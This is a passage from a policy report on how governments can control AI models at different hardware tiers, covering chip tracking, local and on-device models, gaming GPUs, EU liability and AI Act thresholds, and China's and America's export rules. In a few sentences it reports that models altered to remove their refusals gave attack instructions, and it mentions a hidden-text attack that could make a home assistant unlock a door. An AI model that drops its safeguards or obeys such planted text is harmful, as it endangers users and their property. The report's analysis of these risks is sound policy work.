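Ansari cites research estimating that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had started in April 2026, enough would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Older chips would keep working without these features. Ansari argues that regulators could rely on chips that can be broken into, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tried, as with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

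American senators are also considering proposals to track chips, according to The Korea Times. Tracking could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but not which model it was running.

### What stays out of reach?

A cloud company that rents out bare servers can measure their power use and network traffic, but it cannot normally see which model they are running. The software in Ansari's table identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. Telling language models apart would be much harder, because models of the same size make similar demands on a server.

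A government could require cloud companies to inspect what their customers run. But banks and hospitals may have chosen a private server so that nobody else could read their data. Some newer chips also encrypt data while processing it, which protects it from the cloud company and makes inspection harder.

Hosts abroad are another gap in government control. The United States can influence foreign data centres that depend on American chips, but China also makes its own chips. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chip makers had it running on their hardware the same day, according to Sharma. The United States also does not block all exports of its advanced chips to China. Introl reports that since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell H200 chips there case by case, whereas it previously expected to refuse them.

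An organisation can also buy a server with eight accelerators and keep it in its own building. The seller will have a record of the purchase, but no host will have logs to hand over or an account to close.

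## What can governments control when a model runs on a personal computer, phone or other device?

A person who runs a model at home doesn't need a hosting company or an account. Nobody else keeps a log of what they do with it, and the computer can stay offline once the model is downloaded. A shop may have a record of who bought a powerful graphics card, and a model hub may have a record of which internet address downloaded a file, but most people with that card or file are doing nothing wrong. Often the first sign of misuse is a message or image that reaches a victim.

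Governments have more options with phones, cars, robots and appliances. A company usually chooses the model inside such a device and keeps updating it, so a government can regulate the company.

### Laws written for providers

*Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that most AI laws assume an identifiable company operates the model. That company can monitor use, apply filters and answer to a regulator. If somebody outside the EU makes a small version of a model that European law treats as high-risk, and a European downloads it, EU regulators will probably never see it. China blocks many foreign websites, but a person there can run a foreign model after a single download or from a drive carried across the border. China and the EU both require labels on some AI-made content, but a person who controls the software can leave them out, and AI tools can remove them from images.

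Sokhansanj also informally tested whether hosted and local models would write election disinformation. The hosted models refused, except Mistral's, which complied for American elections but not for French ones. The local models, which ran on a MacBook Pro, generally complied. When the request concerned the violent overthrow of a government, most of the local models refused too. The exception, a version of Qwen3-8B altered to remove its refusals, gave instructions for attacks on buildings. Sokhansanj does not claim that the test was rigorous, and the models differed in more than where they ran. The results fit the earlier finding that a downloaded model keeps its trained refusals but loses the host's filters.

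The paper makes six proposals. The ratings of feasibility and privacy in the table combine Sokhansanj's own doubts with some further objections.

| Proposal | Feasibility | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labels on AI-made content | Easy for willing users, but other people can remove the labels | Low, though compulsory tracing would end anonymity |
| "Ethical runtime environments", which are optional safety software around a model | Possible with existing techniques, but the software may slow the model and users can turn it off | Low if any logs stay on the device |
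| Shared monitoring of open-source projects | Researchers have already built tools that scan public projects, but private changes stay hidden | Low, because the material is already public |
| "Polycentric" governance, in which regulators, professions and online communities all make rules | Slow to coordinate, and people can choose the most lenient body | Depends on the rules |
| More say for the communities that AI affects | Suits a hospital or town that is choosing a system, but has little hold over strangers | Low |
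| "Safe harbours", which protect people from lawsuits if they take reasonable precautions | Legislators could pass them, and Ohio has a similar law for data breaches | Moderate, because people may need records to prove what they did |

The runtime environment would help people who want limits on their own model, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster, who would not install it. A parent could use it to restrict what a child sees, for example, and a therapist could use it to block answers that might harm a vulnerable patient. It could also warn users that somebody had tampered with a model they downloaded.

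Safe harbours are the easiest of the six to put into law. Sokhansanj argues that people who fear lawsuits will hide their work, while people with legal protection will document it and discuss its risks. In Ohio, an organisation that maintains reasonable security and responds properly to a breach can avoid liability for the data it lost. Critics say such laws mainly give powerful companies immunity. A California bill from 2025 would have offered similar protection to AI developers that accepted oversight by an approved body, but it excluded people who adapt and use models. A safe harbour could influence a small firm that builds an app around a local model, because customers can find and sue the firm, but it gives no incentive to somebody who doesn't expect to be caught.

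All six proposals need willing participants, and Sokhansanj describes them as a conceptual starting point. Reaching unwilling users would mean monitoring personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

### Why proposals for governable chips leave out gaming cards

The chips that could report on their own work, described in the previous section, would mostly go into data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", examine the version with a separate, sealed processor. They think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, for several reasons:

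- A state or large company that filled a data centre with gaming cards would probably attract the attention of inspectors or intelligence agencies.
- A single buyer who acquired a large share of the cards on sale would be conspicuous.
- Recalling the cards that people already own would be impractical.

Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use exempt cards for fine-tuning and inference, but expect little danger because protected data centres would keep the weights of powerful models from them. That expectation fails for any capable model whose developer publishes its weights. Their argument about existing cards is stronger. Even if every new card came with controls, an RTX 5090 from 2025 could still run any model that fits on it for as long as it worked.

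They also suggest a milder measure, giving chipmakers a reason to sell chips with limited abilities. Game consoles, for example, make it difficult to run arbitrary software. A small tax on more general chips, or on fast connections between chips, could encourage such designs. The tax on connections would make large clusters more expensive but would not affect a single card in a PC. The tax on general chips would apply to that card, but students, programmers and researchers would pay it too.

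American export policy has also been lenient towards gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that sending high-end gaming cards to China required a licence, but the cards could qualify for an exception because their makers did not design or market them for data centres. A later American proposal for limits on chip exports to about 120 countries also spared gaming cards, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA responds to new US government restrictions on artificial intelligence*.

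IAPS recommended keeping the distinction for now, because chip makers can design their products around a technical definition. It also recommended denying the exception to blacklisted companies and for any future card highly suitable for large AI jobs. These measures are aimed at Chinese developers who might buy thousands of cards, and would not stop a person in any country from misusing a single card.

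### Can many gaming cards replace a data centre?

The exemption partly depends on the claim that gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre chips. For training, this is true when the cards are scattered among people's homes, but much less so when they are in one warehouse.

IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. But in 2024 high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, so they offered more computing power for the money. Higher gaming-card prices have since removed most of that advantage. An RTX 5090 at $6,600 costs about a quarter as much as an H100 at $25,000. If the H100 is three times as fast, replacing the 758 H100s in the previous section's training example would take about 2,300 gaming cards. These would cost $15 million, compared with $19 million for the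 H100s, excluding servers and networking.

Somebody with enough money and engineers could train a large model on gaming cards. IAPS forecast that a determined Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the leading developers. The cards would probably provide no more than a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes itself, and better enforcement could cut their number to about a third. The study also cites news reports of Chinese workshops that add memory to gaming cards to make them better at AI work. NVIDIA's software licence forbids using many gaming cards in data centres, but this has little effect on a buyer who doesn't need NVIDIA's support.

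Scattered home computers are much worse at training. Training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold at most a two-billion-parameter model. To train a larger model, the owners would have to split it among several cards that exchange results throughout the calculation. Data can travel to a card inside a PC at 64 GB per second, about 5,000 times faster than over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Some training methods reduce how often computers must exchange data, but Aarne and Petrie still think nobody is ever likely to train a very powerful model on home computers.

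Inference is different because each computer can run its own copy of a model without exchanging data with the others. At the rate given earlier, a thousand people with RTX 5090s could produce 29 million messages a day, and there would be no cluster for an inspector to find.

Gaming cards are a weaker substitute for running cloud-scale models. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would need twelve RTX 5090s, costing about $79,000 in total, so most people who want to run it unobserved would find it easier to rent a server.

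Inference can also support training, because developers train models on generated answers. IFP's *The H20 Problem* makes this point about a data-centre chip that NVIDIA designed for inference and that American export controls mostly exempted. The same is true of gaming cards. A card that generates 100 tokens per second produces roughly 35 MB of text a day, which its owner can upload in seconds. So home computers could produce training material for a large model even though they are too poorly connected to train it.

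### Phones, cars, robots and appliances

The company that builds a model into a phone, car, robot or app decides what the model may control. Owners can't easily change the software in a locked appliance, so safeguards there last longer than on a PC.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) point out in *SAFESHIELD* that small local models shift safety work from the model's provider to the company that builds the product. Their system makes four decisions around a small model: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough reference material for a sound answer, and whether to deliver the answer. When the final check had no access to the reference material, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A manufacturer that buys several good filters therefore also has to pass information between them.

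The experiments covered single questions, not long conversations or a robot's movements. Still, the design suits devices because the manufacturer can change the rules without retraining the model and the system records each decision. If the record stays on the device, an investigator could examine it after an accident, and the manufacturer would not need to collect everyone's conversations.

Governments can also act through app stores. Apple and Google decide which apps their stores offer, and a government can ask them to remove one that turns photographs of people into fake nudes. An app that runs any model file the user chooses is a harder case, because most of its users have lawful reasons to want it. Removal also doesn't affect people who already have the app or Android owners who install apps from elsewhere. A government that can have an abusive app removed may also demand the removal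 of a lawful one it dislikes.

### Who pays when a built-in model causes harm?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes companies pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless. After a correction in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

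Suppose a company builds Qwen 3.5 4B into a kitchen robot and sells it in Germany. The model handles an instruction incorrectly, and the robot burns its owner. The owner can claim against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of sale.

The owner normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury. That could be very hard when the cause lies in a model's four billion parameters. If proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons, and the owner shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever one they have shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

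The model's developer may also be liable, depending on how it supplied the model. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive's explanatory notes, a manufacturer that builds such software into a product should be liable for the software's defects, but the software's author should not. A developer that supplies a model commercially can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

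It is unclear which rule applies to many open-weight models. Alibaba publishes Qwen models for free but also sells access to them, so a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights was part of its business. The explanatory notes also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and weights published without the training code or data may not qualify.

A manufacturer that has compensated a customer can try to recover the money from a liable developer. But common open licences, including the Apache 2.0 licence on many Qwen models, disclaim warranties, and suing a developer in another country can be expensive. Manufacturers will probably bear the cost themselves.

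The directive is better suited to accidents than to deliberate misuse. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so many victims of deepfakes and fraud would need to rely on other laws. Coverage of some accidents is also uncertain because the directive treats software, but not information, as a product. Bad medical advice from a chatbot could therefore be a harder case than a burn from a robot.

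### Who must patch it?

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the directive, it loses that defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update that was within its control. It keeps control as long as it can send updates. An injured person generally has ten years to bring a claim, so failing to update a model after the sale could become expensive.

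The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) deals with security more directly by requiring manufacturers of connected devices and software to handle security flaws for a support period, normally at least five years. As adopted, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Cars and medical devices fall under separate rules.

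*Free and open-source software (FOSS)*, a glossary entry on EU cybersecurity law, explains that the duties for an open-source component inside a product fall on the manufacturer that built it in. The manufacturer must check such components before using them. To help manufacturers do this, the European Union's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the European Commission to set up voluntary programmes that assess the components' security.

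People who publish open-source software without making money from it generally have no such duties. Organisations that support a project over a long period, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. Hugging Face might count as a steward of llama.cpp because it employs the program's core developers.

The table shows how the two laws would probably apply in four cases.

| Case | Who is liable for an injury | Who must fix security flaws |
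|---|---|---|
| A company builds a volunteer's free model into a robot | The robot's manufacturer | The robot's manufacturer |
| A company builds in a model that another company supplies commercially | The robot's manufacturer, and the developer if the model itself is defective | The robot's manufacturer, and the developer for its own product |
| A company substantially alters the robot and resells it | The company that altered it, unless the defect is in an unaffected part | The company that altered it, at least for the parts it changed |
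| A person downloads a volunteer's free model onto a PC | Nobody under the directive | Nobody, so the owner has to find and install any fix |

Fixing a model is less exact than fixing ordinary software, because there is often no faulty line of code to correct. For example, if the hidden-text attack described earlier might make a home assistant unlock a door, the manufacturer could add a filter, fine-tune the model or remove its control of the lock. The last option is the most reliable, because the model could no longer unlock the door whatever text it received, but it is also the only one that customers would notice.

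### What remains when the model is out of reach?

A government can punish a harmful act without controlling the tool behind it. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The law applies equally to images made with a hosted service, a model on a laptop or Photoshop. But it applies only once somebody publishes an image or threatens to, and platforms don't have to remove the image until the victim has found it and asked for its removal.

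Police can catch people who misuse local models when their activity reaches a company that reports it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make sexual images of children. The investigation followed a report from Instagram about images sent to a teenager. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home on constitutional grounds, but allowed the charges of making and distributing them to continue. Prosecutors appealed. If the images had never left the computer, the police might not have known about them, and part of the case would have been weaker.

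Such cases show that enforcement is possible but not that it deters many people. The British helpline and charity figures given earlier kept rising in 2026, although better reporting may explain some of the increase.

Payment firms can act without waiting for a conviction. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies and new laws. Within weeks users had posted thousands of the removed models on Hugging Face. Payment firms have more influence over "nudifying" apps that charge for each image, since those apps cannot easily make money without them, but none over somebody who uses a free model at home. Payment firms may also refuse lawful businesses because checking each one would cost too much.

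Copyright law faces a similar problem. Moody (2026) argues in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that European law relied on a few large platforms to police copying, while local models let people create material without those platforms. Even the existing system has had trouble. A May 2026 report that Moody quotes found that most EU countries had merely repeated the rule that platforms must not block lawful uploads, leaving platforms and courts to work out how to apply it.

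Copyright owners lose less when people run models locally than is suggested by a post on the copyright blog IPKat, which Moody also quotes. The post says that local users' data does not reach AI companies or, through a provision of the EU's AI Act, copyright owners. But the provision requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, and does not entitle owners to see what people type. A copyright owner who suspects infringement by a hosted model's users can ask a court for logs, as the newspapers suing OpenAI did. To act against a home user, the owner would first have to identify that person.

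Moody gives no figures for infringement with local models, so the article is better evidence that infringement is hard to detect than that it is common. Much of the financial harm depends on distribution. A drawing of Tintin that stays on someone's laptop costs the character's owner little. If the person sells it on a large website, the owner can have it removed, as with a drawing made by hand. Owners can also object to an adapter on a model-sharing site if it was trained to reproduce their character. Suing individuals is a poor alternative. American record companies took legal action against more than 30,000 people over file sharing between 2003 and 2008, when they ended their mass lawsuits, but file sharing continued.

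Controls on physical materials matter most for biological weapons. Sokhansanj notes that Evo, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on genetic data, can generate new DNA sequences on a high-end desktop computer. Anyone who wanted to use one would still have to make the DNA or order it. Governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This places the burden on a small industry and does not involve monitoring what people do with language models. Screening can fail if suppliers do not check, if buyers make DNA with machines in their own laboratories, or if a new sequence does not resemble any known dangerous one.

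Fraud has no comparable material for governments to control, so preventing it depends more on better defences. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a company can require an employee to call a known number before paying a new supplier. Both measures work against a voice cloned with any model and against a human impostor. But delays inconvenience honest customers, which limits how often a bank can use them.

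### Should governments scan people's devices?

Scanning software could search for forbidden model files or examine what people type and what the model produces. Searching for files is less intrusive but easy to avoid, because quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its digital fingerprint. The list of forbidden files would need a new entry for every altered version.

Scanning prompts and answers would also catch altered models, but the scanner would have to read everything, including the medical questions, legal advice and political writing that lead many people to run a model locally.

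Scanning personal computers for criminal use of models would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a government scans 100 million computers and one owner in 100,000 is using a model for a serious crime. A very good scanner might detect 90% of these 1,000 offenders and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everybody else. It would flag 900 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The police would have to investigate everyone flagged or ignore most of the alarms.

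People may object strongly even to a narrow scan, as Apple found. In August 2021 the company announced that, before uploading photographs to its cloud storage, iPhones would compare them with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. The system would have missed most newly generated images because it could recognise only copies of known ones.

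Compulsory reporting would be simpler to run. A government could make shops report who buys powerful graphics cards, or make owners register them. Such a register would mostly list gamers and would not show what they run. It would also miss second-hand sales and the many computers people already own. Requiring platforms to report the child abuse images they find is more precise. Such reports have led to prosecutions without requiring anyone to search every home computer.

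Scanning would be easiest to enforce on phones, because Apple and Google could build it into software that most owners cannot change. On PCs, the people most likely to remain under surveillance would be those with no reason to avoid it, because a determined offender could install a different operating system, remove the reporting function from open-source software such as llama.cpp, or keep an old computer offline.

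## Do legal thresholds and open-source exemptions match the tiers?

Legal thresholds and open-source exemptions match the tiers poorly. The main European and American laws on advanced models classify them by training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, while the tiers depend on how much memory a finished model needs. Training compute is a poor guide to who can run a model, because a small model trained on enough text can take more compute to train than a much larger one.

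### Estimating training compute

A common estimate needs only two figures:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The result is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as a multiplication. About two of the six operations compute the prediction, as in inference, and about four compute how to correct the parameters.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so its training took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 32 billion parameters × 36 trillion tokens).

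Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). That puts its training compute at 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The table adds a very small Qwen3 model and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

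| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Smallest suitable machine | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 GB | A phone | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 GB | A PC with a 32 GB gaming card | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 520 GB | A server with eight H100s | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | A server with several H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Kimi K2 needs about 32 times as much memory as Qwen3-32B but took less than half as much computing power to train. Both are below 10²⁵ FLOP, the training-compute threshold at which the European Union's AI Act adds safety duties. Lowering the threshold would not make it match the tiers any better, because any threshold that separated these two models would cover Qwen3-32B, which runs on a gaming card, and leave out Kimi K2, which needs a server.

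Two common design choices cause the mismatch: training small models on far more text than they need, and adding experts to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, or one in 48. In smaller experiments, Moonshot found that using one expert in 48 instead of one in eight cut the training compute needed for the same quality of prediction by a factor of 1.69. A developer that is short of chips can therefore use less training compute by building a model that takes up more memory.

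Future consumer-tier models could cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A dense model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on an RTX 5090, would reach it after training on 42 trillion tokens, only 16% more than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably crossed it already, because a model with its roughly 104 billion active parameters would reach it after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Kimi K2 was trained on.

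### What the estimate leaves out

The formula covers the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission makes little difference for Qwen3, because Alibaba trained it mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens.

It also leaves out the computation used to generate training text. Alibaba used earlier Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. If a 72-billion-parameter model generated ten trillion of them, at two operations per parameter for each token, that would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total for Qwen3-32B would then rise to 8.4 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold but much closer to it.

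Reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning training described earlier, is another omission. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for this stage. Over 170 training steps, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the family, improved its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 70.1 to 85.1. This large gain probably took a small share of the total computing power, though other developers may use much more for this stage.

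The most awkward omission is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly this way, and distillation took a tenth of the GPU time of the full reasoning and chat training. The smaller model benefits from the computing power used to train the larger one, but the formula doesn't count it. If a developer fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, the fine-tuned model's total would rise by about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Qwen3-32B.

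Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers must count some of this extra work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), they must include the computing power used to generate synthetic text, even text they later discard. They can leave out failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models and synthetic text that is already public. The last exception allows a company doing distillation to train on a published collection of another model's answers without counting the computing power used to produce them. Developers' estimates must be accurate to within 30%. If the true figure for Qwen3-32B were 30% above the simple estimate, it would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the threshold.

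### What does the EU exempt open-source developers from?

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model above that threshold may still not count if it does only a narrow task, such as transcription.

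The Commission says training a model with about one billion parameters typically takes 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller but exceeds that threshold because Alibaba trained it on so much text. The rules for general-purpose models therefore cover models in all three tiers, including some that run on phones.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the law as amended to July 2026, sets out four main duties, and open-source developers are exempt from two of them. The table also includes the duty of companies outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which the FAQ lists among the exemptions.

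| Duty | Ordinary developer | Qualifying open-source developer | Open-source developer of a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
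| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Only for a model with systemic risk | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training data or code, so many open-weight models can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

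Some open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption because of their licences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, disqualifying terms include a ban on commercial use, a limit on the number of users and a requirement that some businesses obtain a commercial licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably does not qualify, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence has none of these terms.

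A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. The list of warning signs includes charging for hosted access, which both Alibaba and Moonshot do. But the guidelines allow optional paid services as long as the model itself is free to use, and a company that publishes its weights can argue that its API is such a service. Under the law's explanatory notes, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, putting a model in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

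These licence questions determine who must do some of the paperwork. The safety duties apply to any model with "systemic risk", even if it has an open licence. The law presumes such risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. This could include a model that runs on a gaming PC, though the Commission would have to keep up with a fast-moving field to use this power well.

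Some of the safety duties fit open-weight models badly. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the developer publishes them. A developer can report serious incidents it hears about, but it has no logs from copies on other people's machines. The most useful duty for these models is probably to test for dangerous abilities before release.

The rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B and Moonshot released Kimi K2 before the rules applied, so both companies have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

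### When does a person who fine-tunes a model become a provider?

The AI Act places its duties on the provider, the company or person that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. Uploading the model to Hugging Face does not make Hugging Face the provider. If a developer explicitly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company becomes the provider.

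Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Qwen3-32B, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier example of fine-tuning on ten million tokens with a gaming card uses about a millionth of that. The same card would need about 730 years to reach the threshold.

artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives fixed thresholds of one third of 10²³ FLOP for most models and one third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ mentions only the proportional rule. Even the lower of the fixed figures would take one gaming card more than ten years.

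This rule spares students and small firms a lot of work, but it also exempts people who make a model more dangerous. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so somebody who publishes an altered version will almost never count as a provider. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. It also notes that the threshold is hard to apply when nobody outside the original developer knows how much computing power the model took to train.

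A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case all the safety duties apply.

### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to the country's export control list. For large models, the controls would cover the weights, source code and design, along with methods for speeding up training and inference.

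ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a close reading of the draft, explains that a model would need an export licence if it met any one of these criteria:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a major public evaluation, which could measure overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it.

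News reports differ on how the criteria combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restrictions apply to models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* describes a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and separate restrictions on models that are very large or lead the world. The second reading seems more reliable because it fits ChinaTalk's more detailed account.

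The compute criterion currently covers no additional models. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. ChinaTalk argues that a parameter count suits Chinese developers better because mixture-of-experts designs make their models look weaker than they are when judged by computing power alone.

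A parameter count also follows the hardware tiers more closely. Two trillion parameters take up about 1 TB at 4 bits each, so every model above that size is in the cloud-scale tier. Some smaller models also need servers, including Kimi K2, with about half as many parameters, and GLM-5.2, with about a third.

The ranking criterion could apply to models in any tier. Qwen3.8-27B runs on a laptop, but it might fall under the controls if it ranked high for usage or training efficiency. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body and that rankings often disagree. A developer might not know whether its next model will need a licence until the model has been ranked.

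#### What would happen to open weights?

China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect the Chinese models people have already downloaded. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft also doesn't cover access through an API or app. This reverses the usual concern about misuse, since foreigners could freely use a model on a Chinese company's servers but might have to wait for permission to download a new one.

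The wait for a licence may be short, because China's commerce ministry told the South China Morning Post that it would approve exports of open-source AI as soon as a company applies. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by the newspaper, said it was unclear what that would mean in practice. If approval is automatic, the catalogue would still give the government a record of releases and a way to start refusing them later. Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, according to The Straits Times, so foreign hosts could face delays even if people at home do not.

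The public consultation closed on 15 November 2026, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version yet. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies began with the announcement. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing a model openly, according to ChinaTalk.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in November, after the draft rule appeared. The draft did not stop the release of a model well above its size limit. It may have encouraged Moonshot to hurry, because the final rule would not cover technology that was already public.

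### The United States

In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS excluded all published weights because it judged that, at the time, the benefits of allowing their release outweighed the risks.

BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a foreign government would have little reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

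The rule would not have affected Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2, because both are published and were trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 was a direct instruction to one company and did not rely on a general threshold. A rule against publishing weights would also have faced free-speech objections.

Federal policy still treats open weights lightly. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models do not apply to open-weight models.

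California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish basic information about each new model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments. The law counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which the simple formula leaves out.

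New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also focuses on large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models distilled from a model above that threshold, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing power. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

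Both state laws treat a company that publishes its weights like one that keeps them private, but their 10²⁶ threshold leaves out most open-weight developers. No Chinese model was above it in October 2026, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with less than half that much computing power. A dense model with 40 billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to cross it, over eleven times as many as Qwen3 was trained on. The threshold therefore excludes the consumer and edge tiers for now, along with much of the cloud-scale tier.

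### Would another threshold work better?

The next table applies several possible tests to the two worked examples. The threshold of 200 billion parameters is hypothetical. NVIDIA says its 128 GB desktop can run models up to that size at 4 bits, so the threshold roughly marks the start of the cloud-scale tier.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | Kimi K2 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Ignores memory and much of the benefit of distillation |
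| More than 2 trillion parameters | Not covered | Not covered | Misses many models that need servers |
| More than 200 billion parameters | Not covered | Covered | Developers can build models just below the line |
| High score on a capability test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Results vary with how testers run the model |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Covered | Probably not covered | Misses capable models from small companies |
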